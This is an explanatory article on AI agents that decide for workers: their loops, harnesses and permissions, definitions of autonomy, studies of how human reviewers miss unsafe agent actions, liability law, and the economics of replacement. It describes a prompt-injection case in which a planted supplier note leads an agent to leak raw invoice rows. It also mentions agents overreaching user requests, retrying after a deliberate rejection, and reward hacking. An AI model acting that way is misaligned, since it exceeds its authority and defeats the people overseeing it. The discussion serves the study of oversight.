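# AI agents that make decisions for human workers: the case for them, loss of control, and misuse

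## How an AI agent differs from a chatbot

An AI agent is a computer system that receives a goal, chooses its own steps towards it and carries them out through other software. A chatbot replies to messages and leaves any action to the user. Both usually run on a large language model, a program trained on a huge body of text to continue whatever text it receives. The same model can run a chatbot in one product and an agent in another, so most of the difference lies in the software around the model and in which other systems that software lets the model use.

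Agents of this kind began to spread in late 2023, after OpenAI gave developers a standard way to connect its models to other programs. By late 2026 they had become ordinary products. Programmers use Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, names both, along with the open-source OpenClaw. The business-software company Salesforce sells Agentforce, a platform whose agents handle customer-service questions, according to Scientific American's *AI Agents with More Autonomy Than Chatbots Are Coming*.

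### One refund, handled twice

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop that her new kettle arrived with a cracked lid and that she wants her money back.

If the shop uses a chatbot, an employee pastes in the customer's message and gets a draft reply with an apology and a promise of £45 within five working days. The employee still has to open the order, compare the delivery date with the returns policy, make the payment and write a note in the customer's file. The employee can also delete any promise the policy rules out before sending the reply.

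If the shop uses an agent, someone there has told it once to handle refund requests under the policy. When the message comes in, the agent opens the order and finds that the kettle cost £45 and arrived nine days ago, within the thirty days the policy allows. It refunds the £45 through the payment system, logs the refund and writes to the customer. The employee may learn of the refund from the log, or may never learn of it.

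Customer support is a fairly typical use of agents. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, names it as one of two especially promising areas, along with programming. It picks out customer support because software can already look up an order history and issue a refund, and because a company can measure whether the customer's problem was solved. Some vendors charge only for the cases their agents resolve.

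In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, a post about its coding agent, OpenAI points out that an agent's output includes more than its final message, because the agent has usually changed something along the way. In the shop, the output that matters is the £45 leaving the account.

### Inside the loop

A language model only produces text, so it cannot open an order or pay anyone by itself. The harness is the software that turns this text into action. It runs the model in a loop, carries out its tool calls and sets its permissions. A tool call is a piece of output in an agreed format that names a tool and fills in the details. For example, it might name the refund tool and give the order number and the sum of £45.

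The cycle described in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code is nearly the same in the shop. The harness sends the model the customer's message, the shop's standing instructions and a list of the available tools. The model returns a tool call to look up the order. The harness runs the lookup, adds the result to the text so far and sends it all back. The model then returns a call for the returns policy. Further passes issue the refund and write the log entry. When the model returns a reply without a tool call, the loop ends and the reply goes to the customer. In Anthropic's own example, the agent fixes a failing program in four passes. It runs the tests and finds three failures, reads two files, edits one of them and reruns the tests, and then reports back.

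Reid and colleagues reduce the loop to repeated planning, acting and observing. A plain chatbot lacks the observing step. If the lookup comes back empty because the customer ordered under another email address, a chatbot with no tools can't discover this and will draft its promise anyway. An agent receives the empty result as part of the text on its next pass, and can respond by searching under the customer's name or asking for the order number.

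That growing text also serves as the agent's working memory, and its maximum size is called the context window. Instructions, tool descriptions and every result take up room in it. When the window is nearly full, Claude Code's harness replaces the older material with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific early instructions may be lost. This hardly matters for a single refund, but an agent that processes refunds all day in one session could lose a rule such as "ask a manager above £100" if the rule appeared only in the first message. Anthropic recommends keeping lasting rules in a file that the harness includes in every request.

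The harness also controls permissions, which determine whether a call the model picks will run. The shop can allow order lookups automatically, block account deletions and require a person's approval before any refund. It can also cap the number of passes or the cost of a run. When the harness rejects a call, the model receives the rejection as its result and, according to Anthropic, typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. Trying a different approach is useful when a web page fails to load, but less welcome when a manager has deliberately rejected the call.

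### Training a model for long tasks

Running a weak model in a loop doesn't make it a capable agent. Reid and colleagues attribute much of agents' recent improvement to how developers train the models.

The model first learns to predict the next word in text that people wrote. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue in *Superintelligent Agents pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that this training alone gives the model no goal, and that developers typically add one afterwards by training it to follow instructions and produce answers that people rate highly. They also note that even a model without that later training can work towards a goal if the surrounding software writes the goal into the text, because the model then continues the text as a person with that goal presumably would.

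The later stage relies on reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scored attempts. In outline, a developer builds a practice environment for the agent, such as a program with a bug in it or a replica of a company's website, and sets a task. The model makes many attempts, each a chain of tool calls. A scoring rule gives each attempt a number, such as 1 if all the tests pass and 0 if any fails. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal parameters to make chains like the successful ones more likely, and the process repeats over many tasks. Nobody has to write out the correct steps, because only the result needs a score.

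Reid and colleagues call the variant behind today's agents reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, meaning that a program can check the result. This partly explains why agents are better at some tasks than others. Software can be checked quickly and cheaply, but legal work needs a qualified practitioner to judge it, and a long-range plan may have no right answer to compare with. Refunds fall in between. A program can confirm that £45 reached the right account, but can hardly confirm that turning down a borderline claim was fair. In every task, the score is only a proxy for what the developer wants, and a model can learn to raise the score without doing the job, which is called reward hacking.

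### Three definitions

Researchers have not agreed on what separates agents from chatbots. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition, and the leading companies also define agents differently. OpenAI defines them by what they do, as systems that accomplish tasks independently for a user, while Anthropic defines them by how they work, as systems in which the model directs its own process and use of tools. Three definitions from the research literature are more exact, and each serves a different purpose.

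*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as software "capable of creating context-specific plans in non-deterministic environments". A context-specific plan is one whose steps depend on the case at hand. An environment is non-deterministic if the same action can have different results. The refund agent meets both conditions because it worked out its steps from this particular order and could not count on the lookup succeeding. Mitchell and colleagues want to know how much control people give up, so their definition is based on who writes the plan.

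Bengio and colleagues name three pillars of agency: intelligence, which is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it; affordances, which are the actions open to a system; and goal-directedness, which means preferring one outcome to another. They argue that a system needs all three to pose the risk of escaping human control, and that removing one should therefore remove most of that risk. The non-agentic AI they propose to build is based on this idea.

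Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, write for regulators, who have to tell systems apart. They use four dimensions. Autonomy is how far a system acts without outside direction. Efficacy combines how much it can change with how much its surroundings matter to people. Goal complexity rises as a goal breaks down into more subgoals that the system has to balance and put in order, and generality is the range of tasks it can handle. Each dimension runs from 0 to 5, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score four real systems:

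| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The tool-using model scores one point higher than the chatbot on three of the dimensions and the same on generality. These scores are two researchers' judgements about models that are now old, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. The pattern across the dimensions is more useful. Waymo's car acts more independently than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did but can do far fewer kinds of thing, and a single ranking from "chatbot" to "agent" would hide that difference.

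None of these definitions requires a mind. Many philosophers tie agency to beliefs, desires and acting for reasons, and Mitchell and colleagues point out that AI systems are not known to have any of these. Words like "plan" and "goal" describe behaviour here. Reid and colleagues say a system plans if its output would count as planning if a person had produced it.

### Four hard cases

A thermostat turns the heating on when a room drops below 20 degrees and off when it warms up. It is not an agent under Mitchell and colleagues' definition because it follows one rule and makes no plan, even though the room is unpredictable (people open windows). They do count a similar device, the water clock of Ktesibios of Alexandria from around 250 BCE, among the early precursors of artificial agents because a regulator kept its flow steady. The thermostat meets two of Bengio and colleagues' pillars of agency,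 since it favours one outcome over another (20 degrees over 15) and has a switch to act with. But it lacks intelligence, because it learns nothing and infers nothing.

On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales, the thermostat scores 3 for efficacy, the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its tools, because even a small physical effect earns that score. Its autonomy could be 1, because it performs a single task, or 5, because it performs all of its tasks without supervision. Only its low scores for goal complexity and generality clearly distinguish it from the refund agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the efficacy scores as heuristics, and this case suggests they are rough.

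In a refund program with fixed steps, a language model reads each message and labels it a refund request, a question or a technical fault. If the label is "refund", ordinary code fetches the order, checks the thirty-day limit and pays. Anthropic calls this a workflow and uses "agent" only for systems in which the model directs the process. The customer could not tell a workflow from an agent, since she gets her £45 either way. Mitchell and colleagues would class the program as a router, the second level on their five-level scale, because the model's answer selects a branch but a programmer wrote every branch beforehand.

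Under Bengio and colleagues' pillars, the answer for the workflow depends on whether the system is the model alone, which can only emit one of three labels, or the whole program, which can move money. The payment is also hard to place on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy scale, which sorts environments into simulated, physical and "mediated", where a person has to act on the output. A bank transfer that software makes by itself fits none of these. In practice, the workflow and an agent differ when an order comes in that the programmer did not foresee, such as one for a kettle that the customer bought half with a gift card. The workflow stops or pays the wrong amount, while an agent can look for another way to handle the order, which may be good or bad.

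A chatbot with web search is probably the hardest of the four to classify. Given a question about consumer law, it searches, reads, searches again with better terms and then answers. This loop meets Reid and colleagues' test for an agent. The chatbot also seems to meet Mitchell and colleagues' definition, provided that the model controls how many searches to run; if the harness allows exactly one, the system is one level lower. Of Bengio and colleagues' pillars, it has intelligence and some goal-directedness, but few affordances beyond fetching pages. Nothing at the shop changes until somebody acts on the answer, which seems a good reason to keep calling it a chatbot, even though it has an agent's loop. One more tool, such as the ability to submit a web form, would be enough to make it an agent.

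A coding agent that a programmer leaves to tidy up a company's payment software overnight is an agent by every definition, but its level of autonomy is less clear. Mitchell and colleagues' highest level, the fully autonomous agent, includes any system whose model creates and runs new code, which coding agents do routinely. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe such a system more narrowly, as one that writes and runs code "beyond predefined constraints". By that wording, an agent that can reach only a copy of the software on an isolated machine would fall short of the highest level. The same model would come close to it if its approval prompts were switched off and it ran on a machine that holds live passwords.

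The programmer is also not there to answer permission requests, so they have to grant permissions in advance or risk finding a stalled run in the morning. Over several hours, the harness may replace the evening's instructions with a summary, and early mistakes can compound. A vague task has no natural end, so Anthropic's documentation recommends a spending limit. It also advises developers to use the mode that skips permission checks only in isolated environments.

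### Russell's objection

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubts that agents are new. He told Scientific American that AI researchers have for decades regarded all their systems as agents, and that some are just very simple. His 1995 textbook with Peter Norvig defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it. A thermostat meets this definition, and so does a chatbot, because putting a sentence on a screen is an action.

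Russell is right about the history, and the hard cases tend to support him, since every attempt to draw a sharp line ran into problems. The usual reply is to treat the difference as one of degree. Bengio and colleagues describe each of their pillars this way, and Mitchell and colleagues write of a sliding scale. Lassiter and Bent measure "agenticness", the degree to which a system shows the features of an agent, on five dimensions that include learning and coherence over time. Differences of degree can be very large. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast software that recommends trades to an investor with software that executes trades worth millions of dollars on its own. Both are agents in the 1995 sense, but no bank would supervise them the same way.

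Whether a system has a loop is a yes-or-no matter, but the answer only describes how the system works. Chess engines also have loops, as Reid and colleagues observe, and a loop whose only tool is a search engine can do little damage. To judge how much is at stake, the shop also has to know what the loop can reach and whether anyone checks the tool calls before they run.

People who use agents often do not know this. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which participants were unsure what their agents could do and hesitated over prompts because they could not predict how far the agent would go. Some misunderstood when a person had to take over.

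## What it means to hand a decision to an agent

A shop that tells an agent to handle refunds still has to settle who decides them. "The AI decides" can mean that the agent recommends a refund and an employee makes it, or that the agent prepares the payment and waits for an employee to approve it. It can also mean that the agent queues the payment to go out after an hour unless somebody cancels it, or that it pays and logs the refund. If the employee does nothing, a recommendation or a request for approval waits, but a queued payment goes out.

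One product can mix several of these. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, OpenAI designed its web-browsing agent Operator to ask for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, require active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and decline some high-risk tasks.

### Two ways to divide control

Mitchell and colleagues sort systems by how much of a program's course the language model sets, and list who controls what at each level:

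| Level | What the model does | What people control | What the system controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Produces output that does not affect what the program does next | Everything | Nothing |
| Router | Picks the branch the program takes | How functions work | When they run |
| Tool call | Determines how functions run | Which functions run | How they run |
| Multi-step agent | Decides whether to continue and with what | Which functions exist | Which to run, when and how |
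| Fully autonomous agent | Writes and runs new code | Nothing | Everything |

They oppose building fully autonomous agents because, they argue, people give up some control at each step and face more risk as a result.

This scale describes how a programmer built the system, so it doesn't account for the employee at lunch. A refund agent that must ask for approval before every payment and one that never asks are both multi-step agents, because in both the model chooses which tools to use and in what order.

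Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role left to the user. An operator does the planning and asks the agent for help with small tasks, such as summarizing a customer's messages. A collaborator shares the work and can take over any part of it. A consultant gives feedback and direction while the agent plans and acts. The consultant can pause the agent but may be unable to do the job in its place. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password, or needs approval for a consequential action. An observer can read the logs and use an emergency stop to shut everything down.

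The person overseeing the payment queue doesn't fit neatly into any of these roles. They can cancel a single refund, which an observer can't do, but the agent never asks them for a decision, as it would ask an approver.

### Able to do it, allowed to do it

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a choice that developers make, separate from the agent's capabilities. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each step, while a program that can only use a calculator has a lot if it runs all day with nobody watching.

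Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil turned this idea into a review procedure in *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026). They compare agents to employees, who may be able to do a task and still have to ask first. Reviewers rate what an agent can do, and that rating sets the highest permission level it can receive. They then choose a level at or below that maximum based on the possible damage, whether anyone could undo it, and how much accountability the company will accept. The levels are nicknamed "hands on", "instructions on", "eyes on", "mind on" and "mind off", and Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay within the first three. An "eyes on" agent may act without approval only if someone can reverse the action or limit its effects. Changes that a coding agent saves to version control usually meet this condition, but commands to an industrial chemical process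 do not.

The comparison with employees is imperfect. An employee who may not refund more than £100 usually understands what the limit is for, and knows that refunding £60 twice would get round it. A harness that checks each call separately would let both refunds through. A limit that exists only as a sentence in the agent's instructions is weaker still. Yan (2026) points out in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* that such a sentence is not necessarily enforced.

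### What an approval is worth

Asking the employee first gives her control only if she would notice a bad request. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it, makes it less likely that she will notice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. Training may not prevent this bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, cites a trial in which wrong advice misled physicians even though they had been trained in AI literacy. The review also reports good evidence that AI help improves cancer screening.

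Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how people approve an agent's requests. Each of their 80 unpaid volunteers saw one of four kinds of screen and judged 12 requests, six proper and six that breached what the user had authorized.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Proper requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
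| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The short description is close to what many products show today, and people who saw it approved more than half of the requests they should have refused. More information helped, but it took people more time. The last screen's advantage over the full log could be due to chance, and the researchers call their analysis exploratory.

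Even people with relevant skills can miss many of an agent's mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people who knew Python supervised a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the visible tests did not catch. The instructions had warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions, but they found and fixed the defect in only 28 of the 71 tasks that had one. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a company could not have relied on reviewers' confidence to find the bad approvals.

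Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of that difference may be time spent fixing the defect. Although the numbers are small, a visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between.

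Beginners in Python resolved 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers 57%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This is a problem for a company that moves its employees from doing the work to approving it, since they will get less practice in the work itself. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the more an industrial machine does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. They add that developers often train models on human feedback, so careless approvals could reinforce the approved behaviour in later agents.

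The evidence for lost skill is mixed. Sánchez cites a study in which doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies before they began using AI routinely and 22.4% afterwards. Because the study only compared results before and after, something else may have caused the drop. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used an AI detector. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of examinations beforehand and 27.2% afterwards, not a significant change. Less experienced doctors did not get worse either. But the doctors in both studies kept performing colonoscopies themselves. A clerk who only approves an agent's refunds no longer works through the cases, so we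 can't infer much about her from either study.

### Twenty agents and one reviewer

Suppose a company runs 20 agents and each takes 60 consequential actions a day, for a total of 1,200. A reviewer who works eight hours without a break has 24 seconds per action. If she spends two minutes on each one, she can check only 240, and the other 960 go through without review.

Hossain and colleagues' volunteers took about 24 seconds per request when they saw the exact details of an action, and they approved 43% of the unsafe requests. At that pace, she would need nearly 13 hours a day to read the full log. With the screen organized around overall effects, she would need 11 hours, and the volunteers who used that screen still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

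If 12 of the 1,200 actions are bad, a reviewer who performs like the 24-second group will stop about seven of them and let five through. She will also refuse about 119 proper actions. Her real results could be better because she knows the business, or worse because bad actions are much rarer in her work. Half of all requests in the experiment were bad, while she sees one in a hundred and has good reason to expect the next to be fine. Spending two minutes on every action would take five full-time reviewers, which would reduce the saving that made agents attractive.

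### Reviewing only the actions that matter

The obvious answer is to send only higher-impact or uncertain actions to a human reviewer, as Microsoft argued to the US government's standards agency, according to the Singapore Consensus. This is a good but incomplete answer. It makes sense to spend two minutes reviewing the deletion of a customer's account, but not a change to the wording of a delivery note. The company could save the reviewer's 240 slots for costly or irreversible actions.

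Having a person review only some of an agent's actions requires a way to select the right ones and a reviewer who judges them well. Yan's experiment separates these two steps. In it, 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group had to approve every action. For another group, a model let eight actions through and sent ten to the user for approval, including all seven that went too far. People in that group spent more time on each request, about 12 seconds compared with 8, but they still approved 46% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40% in the group that had to approve everything.

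Those figures probably make people look more careless than they were. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone allowed and many travellers would want. Excluding that call, the rates fall to 40% and 32%. The money and the bank account were also imaginary. Even so, cutting the number of requests did not make people noticeably better at refusing them.

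Automatic sorting will often be worse than in that experiment. Yan also built a classifier that labels an agent's tools by their consequences, so that a user can forbid, say, all deletions. In a simulation of such rules, the classifier failed to stop 14% of the forbidden tools.

A different problem arises when the harm comes from many actions together. Suppose 60 of the day's 1,200 actions are £45 refunds that the policy rules out. Each is far below any sensible threshold for review, and in theory the shop could reverse it. Together they cost £2,700 a day, or nearly £1 million a year. Or suppose a recruiting agent turns down older applicants slightly more often than equally qualified younger ones. Any one rejection looks reasonable, and the discrimination shows up only across thousands of them.

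Hossain and colleagues describe a case with few steps, of which the reviewer sees only the last. A user asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals and nothing else. Text planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. The reviewer sees an approved recipient, an allowed tool and a harmless-looking file name, but not the earlier step that copied the raw rows into the file.

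Some remedies for this don't depend on judging actions one at a time. The harness can stop all refunds once the day's total reaches £2,000. The reviewer can check a random sample. If 5% of actions are bad, a sample of 50 has a 92% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup>), though she still has to recognize it. At two minutes per action, the sample takes her an hour and forty minutes. For the invoices, Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which data each file came from. It detected 89% of 120 violations in their own tests, and when they let it block actions, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43% to 5%.

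Companies can also consider how harm might accumulate before they deploy an agent. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores accumulated harm separately from reversibility, and a high score on either puts the agent in the top risk tier. So reviewing only costly or irreversible actions is sensible when a single recognizable action can cause the harm. For harms that build up, the company also needs totals, samples and records, and caps and monitors catch only the patterns somebody thought to track.

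### Who answers for the decision

Air Canada's website chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after buying his ticket, which the airline's policy did not allow. When he asked for the money, the airline refused. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline suggested to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was in effect a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

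The ruling does not bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information. But if a company is responsible for what its software tells a customer, it is probably also responsible for money its software transfers.

*Moffatt* is about who pays after a mistake, while Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, is about whether software may make the decision at all. It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorized by law or made with the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. A £45 refund would probably fall outside the article, while a refused loan or a dismissal would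 normally fall within it.

Much depends on when a decision counts as "solely" automated. European data protection authorities have advised that token human involvement is not enough to take a decision out of this category, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change it. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. An agent that only "recommends" may therefore legally be making the decision.

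*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that Article 22 of the GDPR and the human-oversight article of the EU's AI Act both rely on human involvement as a safeguard. It warns that people who must approve a high volume of individual actions end up rubber-stamping them. The Act at least recognizes this danger, since it expects the people who oversee high-risk systems to stay aware of automation bias.

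California's 2026 law against firing decisions made by AI alone raises a similar difficulty. Its effect will depend largely on how much a manager has to do before a decision no longer counts as the AI's alone. A manager who confirms each dismissal in 24 seconds has taken part, but may have added nothing except someone to blame. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi complain that the burden of oversight already falls almost entirely on users, who lack the means to carry it. At their "mind off" level, Zheng and colleagues attribute failures to the organization that delegated the authority.

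Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, has asked what happens when an agent signs a contract and then breaks it. The law is fairly clear in the simple case. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly all US states have adopted, software can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. A shop whose agent orders 500 kettles will therefore generally have to pay for them.

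Responsibility is harder to assign if the shop had allowed its agent to order only 50. When a human buyer exceeds their authority, the supplier can often hold the employer to the deal if the employer made the buyer look authorized, and can sometimes sue the buyer personally. An agent has no money and no court can make it pay, so the loss has to fall on the shop, the supplier or perhaps the agent's developer. The supplier also may not know whom to sue, because, as Feng and colleagues note, an agent's user may itself be another agent. A supplier who has dealt only with the last agent in such a chain would first have to trace it back to a person or a company.

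## Why companies want agents that replace employees

A company that gives decisions to an agent may still employ as many people as before. In augmentation, employees keep a task and do it faster or better with AI. In task automation, the agent does the whole task and the employee does other work. In substitution, the company uses the agent in place of an employee and employs fewer people than it otherwise would.

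*Scenarios for our Economic Future*, by economists at the AI developer Anthropic, treats every job as a bundle of tasks. AI can leave a task unchanged, augment it or automate it, and can also create new tasks. In the economists' example, which Financial Express describes in *$44 trillion US economy by 2030*, AI could help a nurse prepare discharge instructions and do administrative work, but physical care would still need a person.

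Suppose ten people answer the online shop's customer messages and each spends 40% of the day on refunds. An agent that takes over all the refunds frees up four employees' worth of time. The shop can use that time for harder complaints, dismiss four people, or not replace the next four who leave. Because the software is the same in every case, a developer can promise that an agent only automates tasks, but the shop's managers decide what happens to the jobs.

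### What developers say they are building

OpenAI's charter dates from 2018, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI), the technology OpenAI aims to build, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system that met this definition could replace people in most paid work, although the charter does not call on employers to dismiss anyone and commits OpenAI to making AGI benefit all of humanity.

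OpenAI's recent statements put more weight on what people will do. In *Our principles* (2026), its chief executive, Sam Altman, writes about empowerment and does not define AGI by paid work, though he says governments may need new economic models so that everyone can share in the value AI creates. *Built for broad benefit* argues that people become more important as AI improves, because they set its direction and decide what is worth doing. Even if that is true, making those decisions could take far fewer people than doing the work.

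The founders of the start-up Mechanize say more bluntly that they want to enable "the full automation of the economy" (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025, *Mechanize, Inc*). They build simulated workplaces where AI developers can train agents by reinforcement learning. These are meant to include the awkward parts of office work, such as interruptions, dealing with colleagues and tasks with no clear measure of success. The founders admit that current models are unreliable and can't carry out long plans "without going off the rails". According to Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud*, they will consider themselves successful when AI can take on nearly everything a person does at a computer.

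Artisan, another start-up, sells an AI sales agent called Ava that finds potential customers and writes to them. In October 2024 it began a billboard campaign in San Francisco with the slogan "Stop Hiring Humans". The campaign later spread to New York, and other posters read "Artisans Won't Complain About Work-Life Balance", according to IBTimes UK's *'Stop Hiring Humans' Billboards Spread Across US Cities*.

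Artisan's chief executive, Jaspar Carmichael-Jack, now gives the slogan a narrower meaning. In *Why we put "stop hiring humans" on billboards* (2026), he says the $2 million campaign was about a category of work, mainly mass emailing and list-building, and that people should still make the phone calls. Artisan retired the slogan in August 2026 and announced that it was hiring its first human sales development representative. Carmichael-Jack also says every customer he has watched had more people in sales and marketing a year later. He gives no figures, and companies that buy sales software may be growing anyway.

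Artisan calls its products "AI employees", Cognition introduced its coding agent Devin in 2024 as an "AI software engineer", and Salesforce markets its agents as "digital labor". These names encourage buyers to compare an agent's price with a salary instead of a software subscription, which makes almost any agent look cheap.

### The promise of less drudgery

Many developers say agents will free people from dull work. Iason Gabriel, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told Scientific American that agents could take over mundane tasks and leave people more time for relationships, personal growth and informed decisions. According to ITPro's *AI let ServiceNow reduce headcount*, Bill McDermott, chief executive of the business-software company ServiceNow, would ask how to free employees for more valuable work. He says that asking whether AI can reduce headcount is "the wrong question".

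This argument has some merit. Carmichael-Jack describes sales representatives who send nearly the same opening line 800 times a week and typically leave after about 14 months. Few people would miss that part of the job. But an agent improves an employee's work only if her employer keeps her and gives her something better to do. The four people the shop no longer needs to handle refunds might lose their wages.

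Relationships and personal growth mostly happen outside work, so Gabriel's promise also depends on shorter hours without lower pay. Carmichael-Jack seems to recognize this, since he calls for a three- or four-day week and a universal income well above survival level. McDermott wants more valuable work for his employees, but he said in the same interview that there were 6,000 people ServiceNow had not needed to hire.

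### Wages as a market

The business argument for replacing employees with agents has four premises: companies spend much more on wages than on software, an agent does the work for less money, a company can add agents almost immediately, and its rivals will use them if it doesn't.

Barnett and colleagues put total wages at about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide, whereas the research firm Gartner forecast about $1.2 trillion in worldwide software spending for 2025. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it also measured its market by the value of labour, putting the work of the world's knowledge workers at more than $40 trillion a year, according to Hindustan Times' *See How Anthropic Arrived at Its Mind-Boggling $40 Trillion Market Opportunity*. Alex Brunicki, an investor at Backed VC, says in Fortune's *Anthropic wants investors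 to believe its market is worth $30 trillion* (2026) that if a model does a piece of work from start to finish, its market is essentially the labour market for that work.

These totals are far more than sellers of agents could earn. Anthropic wrote about making knowledge workers more productive, which is augmentation, and a company's addressable market is not a sales forecast. Employers switch to agents to save on wages, so sellers cannot collect the whole wage. If sellers received $4 for every $60 in wages they displaced, replacing all paid work in the United States would still bring them $1.2 trillion a year, about as much as Gartner's figure for all software worldwide.

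### When a reviewer costs more than the errors

Take an invented task that costs $60 when a person does it. An agent run costs $4 and a review costs $10. The agent fails in 30% of runs, the reviewer catches every failure, and a person then redoes the task for $60. The expected cost per task is:

$4 + $10 + 0.3 × $60 = $32

This is a little over half the cost of using a person from the start. If the agent fails in 80% of runs, the cost rises to $62 and the company is better off without it. The agent saves money as long as it fails in less than about 77% of runs.

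It can do so because a review is much cheaper than the task. If a proper review cost $40, as it might for a complicated contract, the total would be $62 even at a 30% failure rate. A seller's comparison may leave out the costs of review and repeated work. Artisan claimed that Ava works with "no human input" and costs 96% less than a person in the same role, according to Kowatek's *AI company trolls San Francisco with billboards saying “stop hiring humans”*. The invented agent is 93% cheaper than a person if we count only the run, but 47% cheaper if we include review and repeated work.

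Of the $32, people's work accounts for $28. Even a free agent would therefore save the company only another $4 per task, while removing the reviewer could save much more. Without review, the company pays $4 for the run plus 30% of the loss from an undetected error. If that loss is L, removing the reviewer is cheaper when:

$4 + 0.3 × L < $32, or L < about $93

A refund paid by mistake might cost the shop less than that. A wrongly cancelled insurance policy could cost an insurer thousands.

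More reliable agents raise this threshold. A review costs $10 on every run but helps only when the run has failed, so the threshold is $60 plus $10 divided by the failure rate. At a failure rate of 2%, it is $560. As agents improve, companies can expect to save money by removing reviewers from tasks where a single error does more damage.

The threshold also rises when reviewers miss errors. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved many unsafe requests, so assuming that a reviewer catches everything is optimistic. If she catches only half of the errors at a 30% failure rate, the threshold rises from $93 to about $127. If each error costs $100, the company would then have a financial reason to drop her, even though a better reviewer would be worth paying for.

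The calculation also includes only the company's losses. If the agent wrongly refuses a £45 refund, the customer loses £45 and the shop keeps it, unless she complains or goes to court. A company can therefore save money by removing a reviewer whose work is worth more to customers than it costs the company. Rulings such as *Moffatt* reduce this incentive by making companies pay for some of their software's mistakes.

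### Adding agents, and keeping up with rivals

To handle a Christmas rush with human workers, the shop would have to recruit and train temporary staff, but it can start more copies of its refund agent in minutes. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) use cleaning as an example in *The future of AI is already written*. A worker with a vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, while a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms at the same time without any workers. Barnett et al. therefore expect machines that replace people to outcompete tools that help them.

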